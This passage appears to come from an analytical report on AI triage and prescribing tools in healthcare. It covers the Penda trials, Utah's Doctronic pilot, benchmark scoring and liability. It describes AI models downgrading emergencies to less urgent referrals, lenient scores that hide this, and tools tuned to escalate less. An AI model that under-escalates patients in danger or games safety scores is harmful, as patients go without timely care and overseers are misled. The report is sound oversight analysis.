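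Penda randomly gave half its clinicians access to the tool. The study covered 39,579 visits in early 2025 (the paper's abstract says 39,849, but the two groups add up to the lower figure). A panel of 108 doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. Korom and colleagues report relative reductions in errors, together with the number of visits needed to prevent one error, and from these it is possible to work out the approximate rates:

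| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every type, but a panel of doctors still found treatment errors in nearly half of their visits. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the panel.

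The order of work affects whether a patient gets two opinions or one. Suppose a clinician working alone misses a dangerous problem in 20% of cases, and the software also misses it in 20%. If she makes her own assessment first, their misses are unrelated, and she accepts every valid alert, then both miss the problem in 20% × 20%, or 4%, of cases. If she reads the software's answer first and adopts it, the problem is missed in 20% of cases, the same as with the software alone.

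In practice, the clinician's misses and the tool's overlap more than this, because AI Consult receives only what the clinician types. If she never asks about chest pain, it won't figure in her assessment or in the tool's output. Korom and colleagues describe three safety incidents in which the tool could not have helped, because the necessary detail was never in the record or the patient had left early.

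The second opinion also added time, with patients spending a median of 16.4 minutes with a clinician in visits with the tool and 13.0 minutes in visits without it. In this study at least, Penda's tool improved the clinicians' work but made it take longer, whereas a drafting tool is meant to shorten it. A health service that buys AI mainly to save time will therefore tend to end up with the weaker order, in which the AI drafts first and the clinician reviews the draft.

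Clinicians who read a tool's output first don't always copy it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before specialist appointments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, and the researchers found no significant difference in tests, diagnoses or treatment plans. They call this "compelling evidence" that doctors didn't directly adopt the chatbot's output. It is good evidence that the chatbot did not shift doctors' decisions as a group, but it can't show whether a particular doctor checked a particular summary, because a doctor who copied a correct summary would write much the same note as one who reached the same view herself.

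Other tools make suggestions while the doctor is still asking questions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested one and noted a sign of overreliance. Such a tool could prompt Marta to ask about blood thinners, but it could also lead her to stop asking questions once it had named a plausible diagnosis.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice

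At first, clinicians at Penda often failed to act on the software's alerts, the reverse of automation bias. Managers tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which they called the "left in red" rate. Early on, it was 35–40% among clinicians who could see the alerts, about the same as among colleagues whose software ran without showing them. After weeks of coaching and technical fixes, the rate fell to 20% in the first group and stayed at 40% in the second.

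Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the same tool again in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without it and followed their patients for 14 days. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and rejected the rest. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified.

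So these clinicians were not approving whatever the software proposed, but by the panel's standard their independent decisions were often poor. Supporters of delegation have a strong point that a human reviewer can make a good recommendation worse. They can also cite a 2024 trial that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

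The panel may have been too harsh, because its members read records, while the clinicians had met the patients and may have had reasons they didn't write down. One clinician in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. But unwritten reasons are unlikely to explain most of the 716 decisions that the panel thought unjustified.

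None of this had a clear effect on patients' health. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a "23% decrease in treatment failures" but omits that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

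NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) presents the result more favourably. The panel rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the records more highly when clinicians had the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the treatment of high blood pressure, so the tool may have improved the written record more than the care.

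Even so, a second check can matter a great deal to one patient. NPR describes a clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, who took a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose for a cold. The software flagged his fast heartbeat with a yellow alert to check his heart, but Njeri had to examine him to find out what the fast heartbeat meant. She heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

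### Whether clinicians lose skill

The experiments with planted errors tested what happens when clinicians use a faulty tool. People who want clinicians to keep assessing patients also fear that years of using a good tool will leave clinicians less able to work without one.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Some systems use AI to highlight possible polyps on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after they began using it routinely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth. A higher detection rate lowers the risk of later bowel cancer and death.

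The study was observational, so lost skill is only one possible explanation. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. A doctor used to seeing suspicious spots highlighted might also search less actively when the highlighting is off. This would harm patients just as much, but a few weeks of practice might reverse it. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is also a narrow visual skill, so the result is weak evidence about a GP's ability to notice that a patient's history doesn't fit.

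*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial in Norway, states that there is little evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skill over time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better in independent work than conventionally trained colleagues. But the study included only six doctors, so a couple of talented trainees could account for the result.

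Penda's clinicians may also have learned from their tool. At the start of the study, 45% of visits with AI Consult drew a red alert at the first check, and by the end 35% did. In the comparison group, the figure stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that triggered fewer alerts, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

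These results fit the idea that a clinician's skill depends on whether she does the thinking herself. At Penda, the clinician had to commit to an answer and then got feedback on it. A clinician who only approves drafts gets no feedback on the errors she misses. The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it compares different tools and tasks. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that the warnings about trainees accepting a model's answers too early come largely from opinion pieces and surveys.

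### What makes a review a reassessment

A clinician who approves a tool's output has reassessed the patient only if she could have reached a different conclusion and acted on it. This depends on four conditions, and a health service controls most of them:

| Condition | Reassessment | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Marta opens the man's prescription list or asks him what else he takes | She sees only his message and the draft |
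| Time | She has long enough to do this for every draft that needs it | Her timetable allows a minute for each |
| Authority to refuse | She can discard the draft and book an appointment | She can discard it, but there are no appointments and her manager asks why she is slow |
| Record of disagreement | Her own view, the tool's advice and her reason for departing from it are all on file | The file shows only that she approved the reply |

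Independent information comes first because the other three help little without it. Marta could have spent an hour on the ibuprofen draft and still not learned about the warfarin. The doctor who signed the plan for Ruth's asthma had an even better source in front of him, since he could have measured her oxygen and listened to her chest. Doctronic's reviewers in Utah have less independent information, because most of what they know about the patient comes from the software they are checking.

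A practice could sensibly ration Marta's time by letting her approve replies about opening hours at a glance and giving her ten minutes for any message about a new symptom or a drug. Somebody then has to sort the messages, and if the software does it, a clinician should regularly check some of those it marked as safe. Doctors who rated visits at Penda judged that about a third of those that ended with a green light for treatment still had a treatment error.

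Clinicians who are allowed to reject a tool's advice may still be under pressure to accept it. Penda's clinicians kept the final decision, but managers also showed each of them how often they left alerts in red and how they ranked against their colleagues. By the end of the study, the best-ranked clinicians had cut their rate to zero. The panel in the later trial judged about 4% of red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so a clinician who always gives way will sometimes follow bad advice. The ranking probably did more good than harm at Penda, where clinicians were ignoring many sound alerts, but with a less accurate tool it would push them to follow the tool's mistakes.

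A record of disagreement is most useful if it includes what the clinician thought before she saw the tool's advice. *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that recorded this for 50 US doctors. The doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about urgency, risk and treatment, and reconsidered their answers after reading GPT-4's advice. A clinic could do the same for a sample of cases and see how each opinion changed.

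The record also needs to include the clinician's reason for leaving a red alert standing. Penda's managers knew that such an alert could mean that the clinician had never seen it, had not read it, or had considered it and disagreed. A line of free text would distinguish the third case from the other two. The clinician whose patient was vomiting could write "can't keep tablets down" beside the alert, and anyone who later reviewed the injection would know that she had considered the alert.

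## How to detect that the path to a clinician has weakened

To find out where patients get lost, a health service has to measure separately each step between a patient being in danger and getting help. A note such as "can't keep tablets down" helps a manager judge one review, but not find the patients who never reached a reviewer. Ruth's practice could keep perfect records of every case its doctors saw and still not know that its chatbot had mistaken her asthma attack for a cold.

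### A measure for each step

These formulas are inferences from the five steps of the escalation path, not a published or validated scale:

| Step | Measure | Formula | Data source | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool recognises the danger | Missed-escalation rate | Cases that needed a clinician but that the tool did not flag ÷ all cases that needed one | Clinicians' audit of random cases, including unflagged ones | Misses rise, or cluster in one illness |
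| The tool advises care | Share of clear advice | Flagged cases in which the reply states where to go and by when ÷ all flagged cases | The tool's log | Replies such as "see a doctor if symptoms persist" |
| The patient acts | Share who act | Patients who seek the advised care in time ÷ patients who got clear advice | Health records and follow-up calls | Nobody knows what many patients did |
| The patient reaches a clinician | Time to a human | Patients who reach a clinician within the advised time ÷ patients who sought one | Time stamps on messages, calls and visits | Long waits at night and at weekends |
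| The clinician reassesses | Share of reviews that change something | Reviews that alter the diagnosis, urgency or treatment ÷ all reviews | Drafts compared with final versions | Almost no changes, even to drafts with planted errors |

To measure the missed-escalation rate, a clinician has to decide which patients needed a clinician. She should see each patient's record but not the tool's advice, or she may simply agree with it. After deciding, she should read the tool's explanation, because a developer would fix a missed diagnosis differently from an error like ChatGPT Health's, which named diabetic ketoacidosis but then advised waiting.

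The time to a human should be measured from when the tool gives its advice to when a clinician begins to deal with the case, ignoring any automatic acknowledgement. Averages can hide the worst delays. If 95 patients a week get an answer within 20 minutes and five who write on Friday evening wait 60 hours, the median wait is still no more than 20 minutes. If the service leaves out patients who give up, the median may even improve as the service gets worse.

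Cost can also keep a patient from reaching a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises patients in its pilots a free video consultation with a doctor at any hour. But Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* lists a price of $39 or an insurance copayment for a video visit. The fee may apply only to patients the AI has not referred, but that group includes anyone who senses that something is wrong but whose answers did not trigger an escalation.

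The share of reviews that change something is the hardest measure to interpret. A reviewer who changes nothing may have had nothing to correct, and a change can make things worse. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI models and hospital staff extracted the same information from patients' records. The AI was right in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed. A service should therefore have someone else judge a sample of the changes, and plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

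### How the losses multiply

Suppose that 1,000 patients who need a clinician start with a tool. The percentages are invented:

| Step | Share who get past it | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The tool recognises the danger | 95% | 950 |
| The tool gives clear advice | 90% | 855 |
| The patient acts | 80% | 684 |
| The patient reaches a clinician in time | 90% | 616 |
| The clinician reassesses | 80% | 492 |

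0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.49

Fewer than half of the patients complete all five steps, even though none of the five percentages looks alarming by itself. The last percentage is the share of patients whom the clinician actually reassesses. The share of reviews that change something is not a substitute for this measure, because a real reassessment often confirms the tool's advice.

Multiplying the percentages gives an exact result if each one covers only the patients who got past the previous step. A service seldom has such figures. The developer may have measured recognition on test cases, while the practice measures waiting times for everyone who telephones. Multiplying figures from different groups assumes that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. But a stoical patient might play down his symptoms, so that the tool misses the danger, and he would also have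 ignored advice to go to hospital even if the tool had given it.

More patients get through when the same people would fail at several steps. Up to 80% could reach the end if the failures overlapped as much as possible. If no patient failed at more than one step, only 35% would (100 − 5 − 10 − 20 − 10 − 20). The 49% is a working estimate between those limits. Some of the other 51% will get help another way, so the estimate doesn't mean that 51% come to harm.

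The calculation can help a manager decide what to fix. Perfect recognition would raise the total from 49% to 52%, while getting 95% of patients to act, instead of 80%, would raise it to 58%. If follow-up calls worked that well, she would do better in this example to spend money on them than on a more accurate model.

### Scores that hide a downgrade

A tool can pass a safety test and still tell most patients in danger to wait. *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three language models on 200 invented patients with fever, based on patterns in 1,200 real visits to Nigerian primary health centres. The models had to choose "treat here", "refer today" or "refer now" for each patient. "Refer now" was the right answer for 100 of the patients, who had illnesses such as meningitis or sepsis.

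Gabriel and Olawuyi compared two ways of scoring those emergencies:

- Lenient score = emergencies not marked "treat here" ÷ all emergencies
- Strict score = emergencies marked "refer now" ÷ all emergencies

All three models got 100% on the lenient score, but Llama 3.1 8B got 23% on the strict score because it downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies to "refer today". Gabriel and Olawuyi infer that those patients would be told to come back within 24 hours, a delay that can kill someone with meningitis.

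A program that answered "refer today" to everyone would also get 100% on the lenient score. But the strict score isn't enough by itself either, because a program that answered "refer now" to everyone would get full marks on both. The full counts, worked out from the published rates, are more informative:

| Right answer | Model's answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
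| Refer now (100) | Refer now | 100 | 100 | 23 |
| | Refer today | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| Refer today (60) | Refer now | 51 | 34 | 0 |
| | Refer today | 5 | 5 | 31 |
| | Treat here | 4 | 21 | 29 |
| Treat here (40) | Either referral | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| | Treat here | 21 | 31 | 38 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best overall accuracy (68%) and a perfect record on emergencies. But of the 60 patients who needed same-day referral, it kept 21 at the health centre. Neither emergency score would show this. A buyer should ask for the whole table and look for cases that the tool moved down a level.

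The counts are the most useful part of the paper. Some of its labels for the models' faults contradict its own definitions, and its published cost scores do not follow from its printed table of costs. Both researchers work for Iyawo Health, a clinical AI company, and credit its platform with "a 100% safety record to date". Their own benchmark gives readers reason to question that kind of figure.

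Lenient scoring would have hidden the same fault in other tests. In the study of psychiatric emergencies, the 15 chatbots rated all 23 missed emergencies one level too low, so the lenient score would have been 100%. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had models sort 300 messages that people sent to a medical website. The four leading language models made no "severe" errors (two levels or more) on the 26 emergencies, but they labeled only 42% to 65% of them as emergencies.

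### What Utah's figures imply

In Doctronic's first five months in Utah, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget adds that it passed the other 28% to a doctor, and that doctors thought 69% of those escalations appropriate. For every 100 requests, that gives:

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72) | 65.5 | 6.5 (wanted more information) |
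| AI escalated the case (28) | 19.3 | 8.7 (found it overly cautious) |

If the AI should have escalated every case in which the doctor wanted more information, then 25.8 of every 100 cases needed a person (19.3 + 6.5). The AI escalated 19.3 of those, or about 75%, so its missed-escalation rate would be about 25%.

Zach Boyd of the state's AI office has a more favourable view. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), he said that Doctronic had so far been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. In the table, 8.7 of every 100 cases fit his description, but in 6.5 the tool may not have been cautious enough.

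The 75% figure counts each request for more information as a missed escalation, and the state's data sheet gives some reason to doubt that. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second doctor reviewed the cases the first had queried and usually thought the renewal was fine. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. If only the remaining 3% were real misses, the AI missed 2.2 cases in every 100 requests and caught about 90% of the cases that needed a person.

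The second doctor's review could only make the AI look better, though, because nobody rechecked the renewals the first doctor had approved. If a second doctor had reviewed every recommendation and also queried 9% of them, the two doctors would have queried the same 3%, and the second would have queried another 6% that the first had approved. If all those queries were real misses, the AI caught about 64%.

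The 69% is also somewhat uncertain because Fierce Healthcare applies it to "clinical escalations", which may leave out cases that the AI passed on for other reasons, such as a mismatched record. If half of the 28 escalations were clinical, the AI correctly escalated only 9.7 cases for clinical reasons.

| Assumption | Share of cases needing a person that the AI caught |
|---|---|
| Every query was a missed escalation | 75% |
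| Only queries that the second doctor upheld were misses | 90% |
| A second doctor would have queried 9% of all recommendations, and every query was a miss | 64% |
| Every query was a miss, and the 69% covers only half of the escalations | 60% |

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. If there were 200 requests, about 52 would have needed a person. With so few cases, chance alone could produce the reported 75% even if the true rate were as low as about 62% or as high as about 85%.

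Doctors also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If that information left out Walt's failing kidneys, they would count his renewal as correct. So even the lowest estimate in the table could be too high.

Misses matter more when they could cause more harm. In the pilot's first three months, Doctronic rated its tool's disagreements with doctors from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. These ratings are reassuring, but the company was assessing its own product.

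### What a clean record can establish

The rule of three, which puts the limit at about 1.2% after 250 cases without a serious event, comes from asking how unsafe a tool could be and still have a reasonable chance of a clean record. If 1.2% of cases went seriously wrong, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be

(1 − 0.012)^250 ≈ 0.05

or about 1 in 20. At any higher rate, a clean record would be less likely than that. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 cases without a serious event.

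Zhou and Li's test found no severe errors, but it included only 26 emergencies, so by the same rule the true rate could be as high as about 11%. They report a plausible range of 0 to 0 because their method repeatedly resamples those 26 cases, none of which contains a severe error. They do warn that the result doesn't guarantee safety.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since made its test stricter. Each medication group now needs 250 prescriptions, rather than 250 across all groups, before it can leave the first phase, and the office must still approve the move. A good record with statins is therefore no longer enough for the software to renew blood thinners without a doctor's prior review.

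Still, 250 prescriptions may provide less evidence than 250 separate patients. If they came from 100 people who each renewed several times, the evidence would be closer to 100 cases, and the rate could be as high as 3%. The rule also assumes that reviewers would notice a serious error. If they noticed only a third of serious errors, as in the simulation with planted errors in patient messages, 250 reviews would provide about as much evidence as 83 that caught every one, and the upper limit on the rate would rise to 3.6%.

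### When escalations fall

Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that doctors have identified some escalations as overly cautious. Suppose it does, and escalations fall from 28 to 20 per 100 requests. If all eight lost escalations were overly cautious, the AI still catches 75% of the cases that need a doctor, and doctors have less to do. If all eight needed a doctor, it catches only 44% (11.3 of 25.8). A manager who sees only the escalation rate can't tell these situations apart.

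Escalations may also fall without any change to the software, because healthier patients have joined or because regular users have learned which answers get them their tablets without a video call.

A tool that works well can appear to raise false alarms. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a prediction doesn't come true when staff act on the warning and prevent the harm. A manager who mistakes these cases for false alarms may make the tool less sensitive and lose the escalations that were keeping patients well.

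Companies have a reason to welcome fewer escalations, since each one takes a doctor's time. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Oskowitz imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they can today. Utah's AI office requires companies to treat escalation as a sign that the tool is working, and writes its agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That incentive may be hard to remove when the company employs the doctors.

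A service can find out what a fall means by having clinicians audit a random sample of the cases the tool did not escalate. Suppose a tool handles 10,000 requests and escalates 2,800, of which 1,932 needed a clinician. Clinicians audit 300 of the other 7,200 and find that nine (3%) needed one too. The estimate for all 7,200 is 216 misses, so

missed-escalation rate = 216 ÷ (216 + 1,932) ≈ 10%

With only nine misses in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 17%.

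The number of audited cases matters more than the percentage. If 1% of unescalated cases needed a clinician, an audit of 50 would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one, while an audit of 300 would have a 95% chance. For a company with 1,000 renewals a month, the 5% sample that Utah allows in phase 3 would be only 50 cases. Auditors also need more information than the AI's conversation with the patient. The ACP says that whether a renewal is appropriate may depend on factors such as symptoms since the last visit, laboratory results, other illnesses and whether the patient takes the drug as prescribed. An auditor would have to open the record or phone the patient to check most of these.

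Planted test cases are quicker because the service already knows the right answer. Staff can invent a patient with each danger sign, send the case through the live system every month and after every software update, and check whether it reaches a clinician. They can also test the rest of the path by pressing "contact a clinician" at seven on a Friday evening and timing the reply. But planted cases include only dangers that someone has thought of, and a developer that knows the cases may improve the tool only on those.

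Following up patients' outcomes can reveal dangers that nobody anticipated. A service could count how many patients the tool did not refer to a clinician go to an emergency department or die within two weeks, and compare them with similar patients who saw a clinician. However, the results come late and serious events are rare. The service should report the outcomes of patients it cannot trace as unknown, because counting those patients as healthy would make the tool look safer than it is, especially where records are poor.

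A service can use disagreement between two models to help choose cases for audit. Zhou and Li tested accepting an answer when two models agreed and sending the case to a person when they didn't. The models disagreed on 32% to 43% of messages, depending on the pair. When the shared answer was self-care, it was usually right. When it was urgent review, it was right only about a quarter of the time, so agreement can be falsely reassuring. These figures are less certain because two researchers who weren't clinicians decided which answers were right. A service that uses this method should still audit some cases on which the models agree.

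The results are most useful together. If escalations fall while audits find no increase in misses and the tool still passes the planted cases, it is probably making fewer unnecessary escalations. If it passes the planted cases but audits find more misses, patients are probably arriving with problems that the planted cases don't cover.

### Monitoring at each level of human involvement

The evidence a service can collect depends on what people do with the tool's output. Poursoltan and colleagues propose different measures for a person in the loop, a person on the loop and automated operation. They also include silent deployment, in which the tool runs on real cases but nobody sees or uses its answers.

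| Level | What the service can record | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | The tool's answers, compared with later outcomes or an independent assessment | Whether the tool is accurate enough locally, and for which patients |
| Human in the loop | Acceptances, edits, overrides, review time and later actions | Whether approved content is safe, and how much work checking takes |
| Human on the loop | Reasons for escalation, missed or late escalations, time to correction and where patients went | Whether the right cases reach a person while there is still time to correct an error |
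| Automated | Escalations, unresolved cases, staff time, outcomes and safety events | Whether the service remains safe, and how much work is left for staff |

Silent deployment avoids some of the problems with Utah's figures. Clinicians would handle refills as usual, without seeing the software's decisions, and independent doctors would then compare the software's decisions with the clinicians'. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. A silent trial could have supplied some of that data without exposing patients to the software's mistakes. But because patients don't receive the software's advice in a silent trial, it can't show whether they would follow it.

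When a human reviews an AI's decisions only after they take effect, the time to correction is particularly important. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that in phase 2 of the Utah pilot, a doctor's review can come "soon after the prescription is issued". By then, a patient may have taken the first tablet. The pilot should record how often a doctor objects and whether anyone reaches the patient in time.

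Before a service automates a task, Poursoltan and colleagues want it to establish when the tool must escalate, perhaps by first running the tool with a human on the loop. They don't regard automation as the natural goal, and think many tools may always need a person in the loop. Their measures are illustrative and have no pass marks. Finding out whether the arrangement improves patients' health requires a further study, ideally randomised, or at least a comparison of clinics that adopt the tool at different times.

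Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, suggest that a service could set three levels of response before launch. The tool could release some advice with standard safeguards, hold some until a professional confirms it, and escalate the rest. For example, it might release general advice about walking, ask a physiotherapist to confirm a programme after a knee operation, and escalate chest pain during exercise. The scheme comes from a literature review, and nobody has tested it on patients. A service that records the level for each case could also monitor whether cases are moving from "escalate" to "confirm".

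### A checklist for a weakening path

Some warning signs are visible in the design of a tool before anyone has collected results:

| Sign | What to check | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| No visible human contact | Whether patients can see how to reach a clinician, at what hours and at what price | Utah publishes a requirement for free access at all hours; the check is inferred |
| Fewer reviewers as volume grows | How many cases clinicians review each month for each drug or condition | Utah publishes its reductions in review; the check is inferred |
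| Wider scope without new testing | Whether each new drug, condition or model version goes back to full review | Utah publishes separate testing for each medication group; extending it to conditions and model versions is inferred |

Reviewing a smaller share of cases can be reasonable if the number reviewed stays high and earlier results were good, but cutting the share only because of case volume is a warning sign.

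Michelle Mello warned of scope creep, but she accepts in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the drugs in the Doctronic pilot are low-risk. Utah has also narrowed the pilot by removing flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from Doctronic's list.

Evidence from one task can also make a tool look ready for another. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the only publication about Doctronic's technology was a study by company scientists, which no independent reviewers had checked. The software's diagnoses matched those of doctors in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations, but this doesn't show whether the software would stop a refill when it should.

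Utah has published numerical conditions for its "care pathway" pilots, such as Nolla's acne app, which a service could adapt as thresholds for suspending a tool:

| Event | Response | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A severe adverse event or critical failure | Stop autonomous operation and review every case | Published by Utah |
| One missed hard stop | The same | Utah publishes zero misses as a condition for reducing review; suspension is inferred |
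| Agreement with doctors falls below 95% | Review every case again | Utah publishes 95% as a condition for reducing review; suspension is inferred |
| An audit can't rule out a missed-escalation rate above the agreed ceiling | Review every case again | Inferred |
| Patients can't reach a clinician within the time the tool advises | Suspend the tool during the hours when this happens | Inferred |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | Give them fewer cases and more information, and test them again | Inferred |

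The 95% threshold is weaker than it looks, because a tool that never escalates anyone would meet it if no more than 5% of patients needed a doctor. The result also depends on how a service counts agreement. Doctronic would fail with 91% if only the first doctor's opinion counted, but pass with 97% if either doctor's approval were enough. Nolla's first stage requires two doctors to approve each prescription, and by that standard Doctronic would score at most 91%.

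A service should also decide in advance what to do when an audit is inconclusive. Suppose it has set a ceiling of 15% for missed escalations, and an audit of 300 cases gives an estimate of 10%, with a plausible range of 6% to 17%. A rule that suspends the tool only when the estimate exceeds 15% would keep the tool in use. A rule that requires the whole range to be below 15% would restore full review until clinicians had audited more cases. The stricter rule is better for emergencies, because otherwise a company could keep its tool running by auditing too few cases to find the problem.

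## Who is accountable when the referral fails

Suspending a faulty tool protects the next patient, but a patient it has already harmed needs someone to answer for the harm.

Owen, an invented patient, is 44 and has had back pain for two weeks. On Tuesday morning he tells his clinic through its app that the pain is worse and that he feels numb between the legs when he sits. This numbness can be a sign of cauda equina syndrome, in which something presses on the nerves at the base of the spine. Surgeons need to operate quickly because delay can leave a patient permanently unable to control his bladder.

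The clinic's triage software shortens Owen's message to "back pain, some numbness when sitting" and drafts a reply offering physiotherapy in two weeks. Dr Hart, who reviews the drafts, sees only this summary, though one click would open the original. She has 60 drafts to clear in an hour and approves this one in under a minute. On Saturday Owen can't pass urine. Surgeons operate that night, but his bladder never recovers.

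### What each party owed Owen

Owen's lawyers would probably start with negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. He would have to show that someone owed him a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and injured him as a result. Courts usually compare a doctor's conduct with what a competent doctor would have done in the same position, though the details vary by country and US state.

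A claim can fail on causation even when the mistake is obvious. Suppose 70 in 100 patients like Owen keep bladder control if surgeons operate on the first day. He would probably have been one of them, so the delay probably caused his injury. If the figure were 40 in 100, he could lose under the usual "more likely than not" test, even though the delay took away a real chance of recovery. Some US states let patients claim for a lost chance.

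Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product claim against its maker, often without proving carelessness. Owen could argue that software that drops the words "between the legs" has a defective design. In the United States, it is often unclear whether software counts as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product.

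A licensing board, by contrast, gives people permission to practise a profession and can restrict or withdraw it. Restricting or withdrawing Dr Hart's permission may protect later patients, but it doesn't pay for Owen's care.

The developer had a duty to the clinic, and through it to Owen, to test the software on messages like his and to warn about the kinds of facts that summaries leave out. It would probably reply that a doctor approved the draft, but that defence is weaker if it advertised time savings that doctors could achieve only by approving each draft in one minute.

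The clinic owed Owen a system in which a doctor could do her job. It should have put his own words on her screen, given her time to read them, and planted errors in some drafts to see whether reviewers caught them. Its timetable made it impossible for doctors to check every draft carefully, which undermines any defence that its policy told them to. Employers are also generally liable for their employees' negligence, so the clinic would probably pay for Dr Hart's mistake as well as its own.

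Dr Hart owed him the care of a competent doctor. Back pain with numbness should prompt a doctor to ask where the numbness is, and she could have found out with one click. Her legal defence may be the weakest, although she didn't choose the software, design the screen or set the timetable.

The regulator owed the public sensible rules and some effort to enforce them. Owen would find it hard to sue the regulator, because government bodies often have legal immunity and courts often treat their duties as owed to the public rather than to individuals. Regulators answer mainly to legislators, the press and voters.

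*Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an article for lawyers on JD Supra, describes the liability and malpractice rules for AI in care decisions as not yet fully settled. So nobody can be sure how a court would divide the blame for Owen's injury.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

Dr Hart is in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's 2019 article, the human operator similarly absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the system and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems they were struggling to understand.

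Utah's pilots put doctors in a similar position by design. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each of Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name, though no person writes it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents this as a safeguard because it makes a practitioner accountable for every order. Having a named clinician helps a patient who needs to sue, but once the software prescribes by itself, that clinician can discover a mistake only after the prescription has gone out.

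In Nolla's pilot, the state medical board will choose the physician who oversees the reviews, according to HealthDay. That helps somewhat, because the company won't pick its own overseer.

Elish's idea could also excuse too much. If Dr Hart bore no responsibility for what she approved, she would have less reason to refuse unsafe work, and Owen would lose the one person in the chain trained to recognise his illness. Matching blame to control would be fairer. If the clinic had given her the full message, enough time and the freedom to reject drafts, the mistake would be largely hers. Because she had a minute per draft, most of the blame belongs to the clinic. She should still have told her managers that she couldn't review safely at that pace, and a clinic that ignored a written warning would be hard to defend.

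### Doctronic's terms of service

A company can also try to settle liability in advance through the contract patients accept when they sign up. Doctronic (2024) warned in its March 2024 terms that its service was "frequently incorrect" and barred anyone without a primary care physician from using it. By July 2025, the company's *Medical Disclaimer* described an "AI doctor" that could offer preliminary assessments and treatment recommendations.

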